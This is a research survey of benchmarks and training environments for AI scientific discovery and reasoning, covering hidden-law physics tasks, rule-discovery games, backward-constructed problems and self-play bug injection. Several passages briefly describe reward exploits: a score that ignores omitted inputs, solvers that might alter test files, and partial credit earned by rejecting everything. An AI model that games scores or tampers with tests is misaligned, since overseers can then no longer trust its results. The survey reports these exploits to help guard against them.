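*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that a solver in NewtonBench already knows which variables matter. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such knowledge helps. Each of its 97 physics problems hides an equation. The model may run up to 100 experiments, setting the variables and observing the result each time. Before giving its final answer, it may also check one candidate equation against the hidden one. The final answer succeeds if it is equivalent to the hidden equation.

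Chen and colleagues posed every problem with four amounts of background information. At the most informative level, the model reads a full description of the physical situation. The next level omits the description but still explains each variable. The third leaves only suggestive names, such as m for mass, and the last replaces these with var_1, var_2 and so on. The success rates, in percent, were:

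| Model | Full description | Variables explained | Names only | Anonymous variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

These models are well over a year old, so the drop in scores from left to right is more informative than the scores. Every column uses the same hidden equation and permitted experiments. A solver given the full description can in principle derive the equation from known physics and use the experiments only as a check, while one given anonymous variables has to infer the equation from data. For problems with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only with the full description.

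The experiment limit rarely prevented success. In their successful attempts, these two models averaged 7 to 11 experiments with the full description and about 20 with anonymous variables.

### Good predictions, poor explanations

DiscoverPhysics, whose grading rubrics Shetty and Braga-Neto checked, is a benchmark of 22 worlds built by Wiemann and colleagues, who keep half of them private. The agent may have to infer more than a formula, since a world may contain invisible particles, several species that interact differently, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. In each round, the agent chooses the starting positions, velocities and charges of its test particles and when to measure them. It can also run a tool that fits the constants in a proposed law.

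An attempt passes only if the submitted program's normalised prediction error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt each and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were more accurate. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% and 9.1%.

Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. After four rounds of experiments, the model's explanations stopped improving significantly while its prediction error kept falling. Claude Opus 4.7 started worse but kept improving on both up to 16 rounds. Even these two models consistently failed where they had to uncover something unseen, such as dark matter or a third species. Part of the shortfall may come from the two faulty rubrics that Shetty and Braga-Neto found.

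The newer results again cover only smaller models. With ReAct, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6.1% of worlds in one attempt and 18.2% in three. EpiCompass raised these figures to 15.2% and 36.4%. It also cut the prediction error to a tenth, but the average explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

### Hidden functions

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) hides 1,114 Python functions taken from three public collections of programming problems. The model starts with ten input-output pairs and can try more inputs until it has seen 30 pairs. It can also submit up to two complete programs for comparison with the hidden one. If a testing tool finds an input on which the two differ, the model receives it as a counterexample. The model succeeds if either submission passes this comparison. Trying inputs and submitting programs closely resemble the membership and equivalence queries in Angluin's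 algorithm, except that the testing tool may miss a difference.

The best of 18 models, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, or 59.5% when it also saw their original names. A name like "is_palindrome" reveals much of the answer. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are only a historical baseline. Repeating the test now would require new functions, because a recent model might recognise a function from a public collection instead of inferring it.

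### When the prompt contains no question

In all these benchmarks, the model is told that there is something to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. In their framework, LongChang, the model can push, throw and carry balls and boxes in a simulated room, and build tools such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It is prompted to explore freely for up to 100 turns, with no mention that any law might be unusual. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law.

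At the end, the model reports what it found. The report counts as a discovery only if it correctly states the altered law, including the objects and conditions to which it applies, and the recorded experiments support every claim. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges both.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered scenes (16.7%). Eleven other models made none. One of them, Claude Opus 5, also identified the law correctly in 7 runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check in 41 runs and usually failed because it had found only part of the law. In one scene, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. The judge comes from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of bias.

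The best runs contain well-designed experiments. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, which is consistent with an exchange.

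Other models ignored the clue. In another scene, a red ball unexpectedly started to move. GPT-6 Astra put off its planned test to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash noted the motion and carried on. Gemini stopped after 11 turns on average.

Failing to notice anomalies is only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again, but told it to find the altered laws and gave it a clue for each scene. It succeeded in 12 of 42 runs instead of 7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A limit of 500 turns didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. When it couldn't build tools, it succeeded in only 2 runs.

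Looking harder for anomalies also risks false findings. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of all reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

### Games with unknown rules

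Models do much better on *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), a set of 70 text games. The player sees a short string of symbols and a few possible actions, and must discover what the actions do and how to win. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a sandbox for experiments. The score is the number of games won, with no penalty for extra steps within the limit. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt.

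Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition. Gemini could therefore plan and act well enough to win almost every game, but it often failed to discover the rules on its own.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, gave a model a more systematic way to find them. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write its current theory of the game as a program that predicts what the player will see after each action. It then works as follows:

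1. The scaffold runs the program on every action taken so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to revise the program.
2. The model searches for a good plan inside the program, without using up moves in the real game. The aim can be to win or to set up an experiment.
3. The scaffold carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

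The mismatch then becomes new evidence for the next revision. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games at its maximum reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done about equally well on the public and private games, so the public ones are probably not much easier. This is how many GPT-6 Astra won at each level of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Basic scaffold | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
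| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Schema helped most at medium effort, where it raised the total to what the basic scaffold reached at maximum effort. A low score can therefore reflect too little reasoning, as it did in Lorup, where a tight token limit held back DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Most of the contrast between 21 of 21 games with Schema and 7 of 42 runs in LongChang must come from the tasks rather than from writing programs, since the same model won 19 games without Schema. A game has levels to win, and a player that loses a life learns that something in its theory or plan was wrong. LongChang has no goal, and nothing in it signals that an explanation is incomplete. It is also scored differently, because a player can win a game without being able to state its rules in full, while LongChang requires the whole law and the evidence for it.

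### What the scores measure

Success on these benchmarks depends on the choice of experiments, the interpretation of the results and the scaffold. Some studies have varied one of these factors at a time.

In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) used a script instead of the model for most of the experimenting in NewtonBench's simplest setting. The script first varies one input at a time and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements, which can directly reveal the form of a simple law. For example, if doubling the distance divides the force by eight, the exponent is −3, because 2³ = 8. The model then proposes laws, the script chooses further measurements, and the model writes the final answer in response to a fresh prompt.

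On laws of medium difficulty, this procedure cut GPT-4.1's measurements per task from 43.0 to 8.9, but symbolic accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. Part of the reduction in measurements comes from the comparison's rules, which limited the script to four measurements at a time after the initial ones but set no such limit for the model.

The method of choosing measurements made little difference. GPT-4.1 recovered 11 of 24 laws when the script chose measurements at random, and 10 when it chose those on which the proposed laws disagreed most. For a simple formula without noise, almost any new measurement is informative.

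In DiscoverPhysics, the two strongest models did clearly worse with random experiments than with experiments they chose themselves. A force that changes over time, for instance, shows up only if the solver measures at enough different times. But the open-weight models did about as well with random experiments as with their own. A benchmark therefore tests how well a model chooses experiments only if a poor choice would hide the answer and the model can make a better one.

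Models also misread the evidence they have. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 attempts at NewtonBench by a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Type of error | ReAct | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the model's own data did not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Too narrow a search for explanations | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Keeping a hypothesis despite recognising contrary evidence | 15.7% | 9.5% |

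EpiCompass made the model better at judging the hypotheses it had, but did less to broaden its search for new ones.

A scaffold can also do part of the inference itself. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scaffold that fits laws to the measurements and tests them on new predictions before the model may rely on them. In the Reactor Lab, a set of simulated tasks about finding quantitative laws, this scaffold completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while every other scaffold tested completed none. The difference shows how much this procedure adds, but the scores reflect the model and the scaffold together.

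Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee an efficient solution either. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also tested Schema on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games scored on how few actions the player needs. In one level, a version without the planning tool had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier transitions. That version still needed 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full version, because the model had to work out the route itself.

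### From a score to a training task

A low score shows that a model has room to improve, but not that training on the task would improve it. A model that succeeds in 40% of its attempts may have a 40% chance on every task, which gives GRPO a lot to learn from. Or it may solve the same 40% of tasks every time and never the rest, in which case GRPO learns nothing because all attempts at a given task get the same reward.

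Repeated attempts help to tell these cases apart. If every world in DiscoverPhysics were equally hard for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a 26.4% chance of passing per attempt, it would pass 78% of the worlds at least once in five attempts. It passed only 50%, and failed all five attempts in the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, passed none of the worlds, so training it would require easier worlds or partial credit to give it more to learn from.

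Wiemann and colleagues think the gap in results between one attempt and five suggests that reinforcement learning could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics. They caution that higher scores would not show that the model had become better at scientific discovery in general. Testing that would require training a model and evaluating it on different tasks.

A benchmark may also be too small or too easy to exploit for use in training. Experts curated the 108 laws in NewtonBench by hand, and Zheng and colleagues say they did not intend it as a training set. Its prediction score can also be exploited because it ignores inputs for which a submitted function returns no number. Mandve and Fernando found one submission that gave predictions for only 770 of 4,259 test points and still received a finite error score. This distorts a few results in an evaluation, but in training it would reward a model for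 leaving out the difficult inputs.

Wei and colleagues then trained a model on tasks like those in CodeARC, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4o the hidden function because it was often too weak to produce useful examples otherwise. GPT-4o wrote out informative queries and the reasoning behind them, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from these records without seeing the function. Training on 5,405 generated functions improved the smaller model's success rate, which started below 20%, by up to 31% in relative terms. The stored function was therefore useful for writing training examples as well as for checking answers. But the test used the same kind of task as the training, so the gain shows only that the model got better at recovering Python functions.

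## Training on problems built from their answers

The simplest way to make a task that is harder to solve than to create is to start with the answer. The designer draws an answer at random, computes a problem that has that answer, and asks the model to recover it. For example, the designer can multiply two primes and ask for the factors. The model sees the whole problem from the start and needs no experiments, so the only difficulty is the computation.

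### Integration in reverse

Suppose a generator picks the function x² sin x. It differentiates the function to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and the task is to find a function with that derivative. Differentiation takes a computer a few mechanical steps. Integration is much harder. A complete description of the Risch algorithm, the general method, takes over 100 pages, and some short functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral that can be written with the usual operations. The generator avoids this difficulty by starting from an integral. Checking is also easy, because the verifier only has to differentiate the response and compare the result with the problem. It therefore also accepts x² sin x + 5, which is equally correct.

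Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this backward method to train a small transformer to write integrals. They trained it to imitate solutions, without reinforcement learning, and compared three generators. The forward generator draws a function at random, asks the computer algebra program SymPy for its integral, and throws the function away if SymPy fails. The third generator uses integration by parts. If F and G are random functions with derivatives f and g, then

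∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

so whenever the integral of fG is already in the collection, the integral of Fg follows without a solver.

The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved, counting a problem as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right:

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
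| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward model solved almost all the problems from its own generator but just over a quarter of those from the forward generator. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x.

The cause is that drawing answers at random also fixes which problems are common and which are rare. Take x³ sin x, whose integral is

−x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x.

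A backward generator produces this short problem only if it draws that long answer with every coefficient correct. If it draws a 2 instead of the 3, the problem becomes x³ sin x − x² cos x − 2x sin x. The terms of a random expression seldom cancel when differentiated, so the derivative is usually longer than the expression. Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 and their answers 50. A model trained only on backward problems learns that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is false for most forward problems.

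The forward generator is also biased, because it keeps only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy could solve only 30% of the backward test. A model therefore has an advantage on a test set from the same generator as its training data. On 500 backward problems, Lample and Charton's model solved 99.6% and the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem, but only the model had been trained on backward problems.

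The model trained on all three kinds of problem solved at least 94% of the problems in every test. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that this training may not remove the bias, because the model might just have learned each generator's patterns. It also finds the training and test expressions far too similar. Only testing on problems from some other source could show whether the bias is gone.

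With reinforcement learning, a designer can instead sample functions directly, without solving them, because the verifier needs only the problem to check an answer. Every rollout on a function with no expressible integral would earn zero. This would waste computation but teach the model nothing false, since equal rewards give no training signal.

### The same bias in a harder problem

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) applied backward construction to a problem with no known general method. A Lyapunov function proves that a system of differential equations is stable. Like height in a bowl, it is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves.

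To build a problem, start with the bowl, for example V = x² + y². Motion straight downhill would be x′ = −x and y′ = −y, where the primes mark rates of change. Then add some motion along the level lines of the bowl, which changes the direction but not the height, such as xy in the first equation and −x² in the second. The solver sees only the result:

- x′ = −x + xy
- y′ = −y − x²

V changes at the rate 2x·x′ + 2y·y′. The added terms cancel in this sum and leave −2x² − 2y², so V always falls until the system is at rest.

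Without the sideways motion, the solver could recover V by ordinary integration, which is much easier. Alfarano and colleagues also had to keep the form of the problem from revealing the answer. For instance, a polynomial's roots are obvious when it is written as (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7), but not when it is expanded to x³ − 15x² + 71x − 105.

They trained a model on a million such systems. It solved nearly all new backward problems, but only 73% of a forward set in which a conventional solver had found Lyapunov functions. It solved 35% of another forward set, where the task was to find barrier functions. A barrier function meets a slightly weaker condition and need not be a Lyapunov function, so the change of task explains part of the lower score. Adding 300 forward barrier problems to the million training examples raised the first score from 73% to 83% and the second from 35% to 89%. A designer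 whose solver works only on easy cases can therefore use it to correct much of the bias.

The most convincing test used random systems from neither kind of generator. Alfarano and colleagues removed the obviously unstable ones and kept 60,412 with two to five equations. The mixed model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of them, compared with 2.1% for the best existing method and 8.0% for a model trained only on forward barrier problems. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

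### Breaking working code

In software, the answer is a working program and the problem is the same program with a bug in it. The project's tests serve as the verifier. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model play both sides:

1. As the injector, the model explores a code repository, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail. It then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
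2. A program checks that the tests passed before the change and fail after it. It also restores each changed file on its own, to confirm that every one of them contributes to the bug.
3. As the solver, the model receives the broken code and the tests that the injector took out. It earns +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise.

The environment deletes the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original code. Before scoring, it restores the original test files in case the solver has altered them.

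The model was the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, before its own reinforcement learning. Self-play training raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on the 731 harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and ready-made tests. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, and the self-play solver saw no such descriptions in training, so the gain is not just familiarity with the format.

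The distribution problem arose here too. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the injector settled on one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when the injector was asked to remove large pieces of code, and most when those removals were mixed with bugs that undo past changes to the project. *BugPilot* (2025) seeks more natural bugs by having an agent add a feature to a program and keeping the attempts that break an existing test, since many real bugs arise that way.

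### Libraries of generators

A single generator trains a single skill, so several groups have built large libraries of generators, some of which construct problems backward from their answers. Zeng and colleagues' RLVE makes integration problems by differentiating functions, and Sudokus by blanking cells in a finished grid. Many other generators draw a problem and compute the answer with a program, as with sorting a list. The task is still hard for a model that must work it out in text without running code.

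*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) has only 28 families of tasks, but more variety within each than the other libraries. Where another library might offer the Towers of Hanoi, *Reasoning Core* generates a new planning problem with its own objects and rules. External programs such as theorem provers check the answers.

The table compares results outside each library's own tasks. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 reasoning tasks, and BBEH is its harder successor.

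| Library | Base model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (mathematics generators) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | before training | MATH 48.5 → 58.2, GSM8K 76.2 → 76.7 |
| Reasoning Gym (mathematics generators) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | before training | MATH 45.1 → 46.2, GSM8K 77.1 → 77.6 |
| RLVE (400 environments) | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | more training on its original data | average of six benchmarks +3.37 points, against +0.49 |
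| ReSyn (418 environments) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | before training | BBH 65.9 → 75.2, BBEH 11.2 → 14.3, GSM8K 82.3 → 91.4 |
| Reasoning Core (28 families) | models with 56 and 68 million parameters | the same text without generated data | lower loss on the answers of 15 reasoning tasks |

Of the four Reasoning Gym results, only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than the measurement error. Llama trained on the same kinds of problem for more steps but gained little, so the benefit depends heavily on the base model. Stojanovski and colleagues found larger effects on tasks within the library. Training Qwen on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%, although it had not trained on either subject. But training on algebra slightly lowered its score on ARC puzzles, which involve visual patterns, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

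Training ProRL-1.5B-v2 on RLVE's new environments for 1,100 GPU hours improved it about seven times as much as training it on its old data for 3,600 hours. But the model had already trained on the old data for over 20,000 GPU hours and had stopped improving, so almost any good new data might have done better. Zeng and colleagues made a fairer comparison with DeepMath-103K, starting both runs from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, RLVE led by about two points on average. The two were close on the AIME mathematics competition, and RLVE was ahead on code and logic, which DeepMath does not cover.

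Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the environments in *ReSyn*. The 9.3-point gain on BBH was measured without examples in the prompt. With three worked examples, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, so a prompt could supply much of what training added. Claude had also seen one problem from each BBH task when it proposed topics for the environments, so BBH was not fully independent of the training. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer to each task scores 13.1%, only slightly below the trained model's 14.3%. The gains in mathematics are stronger evidence of transfer.

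*ReSyn* also shows how much training depends on correct rewards. Training brought the BBH score only to 68.8% when Claude worked out the reference answers by reasoning in text, but to 74.9% when it wrote code to compute them. Rules that check an answer without a reference answer brought it to 75.2%, so most of the benefit came from running code.

Lacombe and colleagues added generated problems from their library to half a billion tokens of ordinary text and trained very small models on the mixture. The best results came when about a third of the mixture was generated. But the mixture was larger than the text alone, so the experiment doesn't show that generated problems help more than the same amount of extra text would. The researchers have not yet tested the library with reinforcement learning.

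### Starting from zero successes

All these methods need the model to succeed sometimes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked in *RL Grokking Recipe* what can be done when it never does. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write the factory as a program in a language invented for the study. One type of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and branches on the result, and the other adds a colour at the end. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

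Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly, so the model could learn from differences in reward between failed programs. This partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, with hardly any puzzles fully solved. One likely reason is that a program can get a good deal of credit by rejecting every tape, which is correct whenever the pattern is absent.

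They then returned to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from the partly trained model. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved nearly every test puzzle. Sudden success after a long stretch without visible progress is called grokking.

Some attempts probably succeeded during the flat stretch. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, more than half of the steps would contain a success to reinforce. The partial credit only had to raise the success rate from almost zero to a very low level, much as revealing part of the solution did in chain-of-parities. The delay also fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' caution that 500 to 1,000 steps may be too few for a new strategy to appear.

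The recipe does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the same model on basic problems of six kinds, such as rotating containers or several balls at once. It then solved 70–85% of new basic problems and 50–75% at the next level, but under 10% at the hard level. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of the kinds, although it had only practised them separately. Its success rate stayed near 0% on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, in which special starting positions make a ball repeat its path forever.

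### More problems, more kinds or better-matched difficulty

Once a generator exists, further instances are the easiest thing to add and seem to help least. *ReSyn* held the total at about 16,000 instances and changed how many environments they came from:

| Environments | Instances from each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

The largest collection performed clearly best, but 100 environments did slightly worse than 25. Each row comes from one random selection of environments, so the results may depend as much on which environments were selected as on how many. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Their results were steadier, with every model's accuracy improving with each larger collection. Even the single environment could generate unlimited new problems, so a shortage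 of problems cannot explain the difference.

The number of environments can still be a poor guide to how much training on them helps. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 520 generators of visual problems, each of which fixes the answer before drawing the picture. Training on all of them raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on outside benchmarks by 2.6 points. They also trained separate copies of the model on one category each. The 30 counting generators added 1.4 points, while the 104 generators of patterns and logic puzzles added only 0.2. The 144 diagram generators added 2.0, most of the gain from the full set.

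Matching difficulty to the learner mainly determines how much of the computation is useful. Zeng and colleagues found that adaptive levels also beat fixed ranges when they trained on 256 environments at once. A fixed range of 0 to 20 included every level the adaptive runs reached, yet it gave worse results for all four models. Stojanovski and colleagues saw the same effect on a much smaller scale, in a task of spelling words backwards. A model that began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones when it passed 70% ended up better, even on the longest words, than one that practised all lengths from the start.

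Both groups had a setting that reliably makes problems harder. The code-breaking study had no such setting, so the injector had to learn what makes a bug hard only from the share of repair attempts that succeeded. Rewarding it for bugs that the solver fixed rarely but not never worked hardly better than rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that this one noisy number gave the injector too little information. Keeping the bugs up to date mattered more, since a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one whose injector kept learning alongside it. *SWE-growth* (2026) gives the injector more to work with by building new bugs from the tasks that the solver failed in the previous round.

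Practice on problems of suitable difficulty can still fail if they are the wrong kind. Sun and colleagues also tried preparing the model for the HAS puzzles with easier puzzle families instead of partial credit. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the number with a threshold. The two families were about equally hard. The first copy later mastered HAS, which also involves finding patterns, while the second copy's success rate stayed low.

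## Training on environments with a hidden process

Two studies from September 2026 trained language models on tasks that withhold part of the problem, so the model has to discover it by acting. When a model integrates a function, by contrast, it can read the whole problem before it starts. One study hides the numbers in a planning problem, and the other hides the rules of a puzzle. Both report gains on outside benchmarks, but their tests seem to give conflicting results on how much the hiding matters.

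### Solving the problem first

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start from a mathematical problem and build the environment around it. Their system, VHD-Play, works in this order:

1. A sampler draws the numbers for a textbook planning problem, such as the daily demand for several products.
2. A conventional solver computes the best possible result and the result of a simple default plan.
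3. A language model, the "setter", receives the numbers and a passage from a real document. It writes a scenario with a database, an instruction and at least ten tools for the agent.
4. A program plays the solver's best plan through the finished tools, and the environment is kept only if the result matches the solver's.

Many other systems have a language model write the environment first and the check afterwards, so the check may not match the environment. The replay in step 4 covers eight of the eleven problem families, but not bargaining, which is one of the three families used for training.

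In one environment, the agent runs a hardware warehouse for six days. One truck a day can bring up to six units, and every trip costs a fixed 37.69. The warehouse holds at most five units of each product, storing them costs money, and a customer who finds an empty shelf does not come back. The agent sees a forecast for each product, which may be wrong. Probing a product shows its true demand for all six days:

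| Product | Price minus order cost | Forecast | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo motor | 6.76 | 5, 5, 5, 2, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 4, 2, 4, 2 |
| Optical encoder | 8.92 | 1, 5, 2, 5, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 2 |
| Thermal unit | 7.49 | 3, 5, 5, 5, 2, 5 | 3, 6, 3, 5, 4, 5 |

Encoders are the most profitable product, but four of them bring in only 35.68, so a truck needs to carry at least five units to cover its cost. An agent that orders a little every day therefore loses money, and ordering ahead requires it to predict what will happen over the next few days.

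The default plan trusts the forecasts and never probes. It ends with 22.74, while the best plan ends with 45.01. The reward places the agent's result u between the default u₀ and the optimum u*:

r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), cut off at 0 and 1.

A result of 40 would score 17.26 / 22.27, or about 0.78. GRPO can therefore learn from differences between imperfect plans, although every plan below the default scores 0.

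Shen and colleagues built 3,300 environments at 1 to 3 cents each, or $33 to $99 in language-model fees for the whole set. This excludes the work of adding a new family, which needs a sampler, a solver and code to connect them to the environment. Textbooks and software libraries supply much of that.

They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO on 2,176 of the environments, with 16 rollouts in each, for only 34 updates. The table gives average rewards on new environments:

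| Family | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | yes | 0.449 | 0.912 |
| Vehicle routing | yes | 0.148 | 0.866 |
| Bargaining | yes | 0.047 | 0.555 |
| Knapsack (choosing items under a shared budget) | no | 0.117 | 0.843 |
| Linear programming | no | 0.143 | 0.661 |
| Quadratic programming | no | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Stopping (take an option or pass it up for good) | no | 0.350 | 0.767 |
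| Search (pay to inspect each option) | no | 0.310 | 0.376 |
| Facility location, limited probes | no | 0.390 | 0.646 |
| Scheduling, limited probes | no | 0.522 | 0.607 |
| Scheduling with due dates, limited probes | no | 0.390 | 0.537 |

Shen and colleagues' main figure is an average over five tasks, namely inventory, routing, knapsack and the two kinds of programming. It rose from 0.204 to 0.815, though training had covered only inventory and routing. Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model, averaged 0.429 on the same five tasks. All these results come from one training run and one round of evaluation.

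Performance also improved on three benchmarks with different tools and scoring. As a control, Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model for the same number of updates on EnvScaler, a public collection of environments that were built before their checks.

| Benchmark | Before | After VHD-Play | After EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4, ten tests of tool use (average) | 61.25 | 64.08 | 58.56 |
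| TravelBench, quality of travel plans | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.753 |
| E-Commerce Bench, balance after 365 days | 54,294 | 182,844 | 52,661 |

The shop result looks the most impressive, but it is based on five runs per model, and one of the untrained model's five ended in bankruptcy. Running a shop also resembles managing stock, and E-Commerce Bench comes from largely the same researchers. TravelBench has only 20 tasks. The control shows that interactive practice with computed rewards alone is not enough to produce these gains, but the two collections differ in too many ways to attribute the gains to the order of construction.

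### Building what it cannot solve

The setter does not have to be a stronger model than the one in training. Shen and colleagues asked an untrained copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for 30 environments. It delivered 22, of which 21 passed the replay check. The same model then served as both setter and student on knapsack problems of growing size, with a fresh copy trained at each size:

| Items and periods | Before training | After training |
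|---|---|---|
| 6 items, 5 periods | 0.432 | 0.843 |
| 8 items, 7 periods | 0.321 | 0.872 |
| 9 items, 9 periods | 0.237 | 0.912 |
| 11 items, 11 periods | 0.085 | 0.946 |

At the largest size, the model could build environments in which it earned almost nothing as a player. This is possible because the setter receives every number and a conventional program has already found the optimum, so the setter only has to write a story and working code. *ReSyn* made a similar point about language models that write checking rules for problems they cannot solve.

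The designer avoids the inference but still needs a working solver for the optimisation, which is why the families come from textbooks and the instances are small. For routing, the exact method considers every subset of the sites, so each added site doubles the number of subsets. Seven sites have 128 subsets, but 40 would have about a trillion.

### Hidden rules on a grid

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides the rules of its puzzles. The puzzles follow the video game *The Witness*, where the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. The path has to satisfy unexplained rules, which in the original game may include separating black squares from white ones. The model sees the board as text. It can move in four directions, submit the path or start again, and it has to work out which action moves in which direction. When it submits a wrong path, the board highlights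 the cells that broke a rule.

A pipeline called WitnessForge turns a rule described in ordinary language into a game. Language models write two separate implementations of the rule, and a program compares them on every possible path across a set of test boards. If the two versions still disagree after several repairs, the pipeline discards the rule. It also checks that removing the rule makes more paths valid, since otherwise the rule would make no difference.

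Most of the filtering applies to levels. The pipeline keeps a level only if its shortest solution takes at least five actions, simple strategies fail on it, and random play solves it at most once in 250 attempts. This removed 97% of the candidate levels and left 760, which implies that the pipeline generated about 25,000. It then orders the levels so that each plausible wrong rule fails on at least one. Finally, a language model plays the game without knowing the rule. The checks eliminated five of the 42 candidate rules, mostly because models could not learn them from play. Some current model can therefore discover each surviving rule.

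The collection has 22 training games, called WitnessGym, and a benchmark of 8 public validation games and 17 private test games. A test game has 20 levels and ends if the player takes 300 actions on a level without solving it. The score for a solved level is the number of actions a person takes divided by the number the model takes, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the first five levels, with later levels counting for more. A model that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7.

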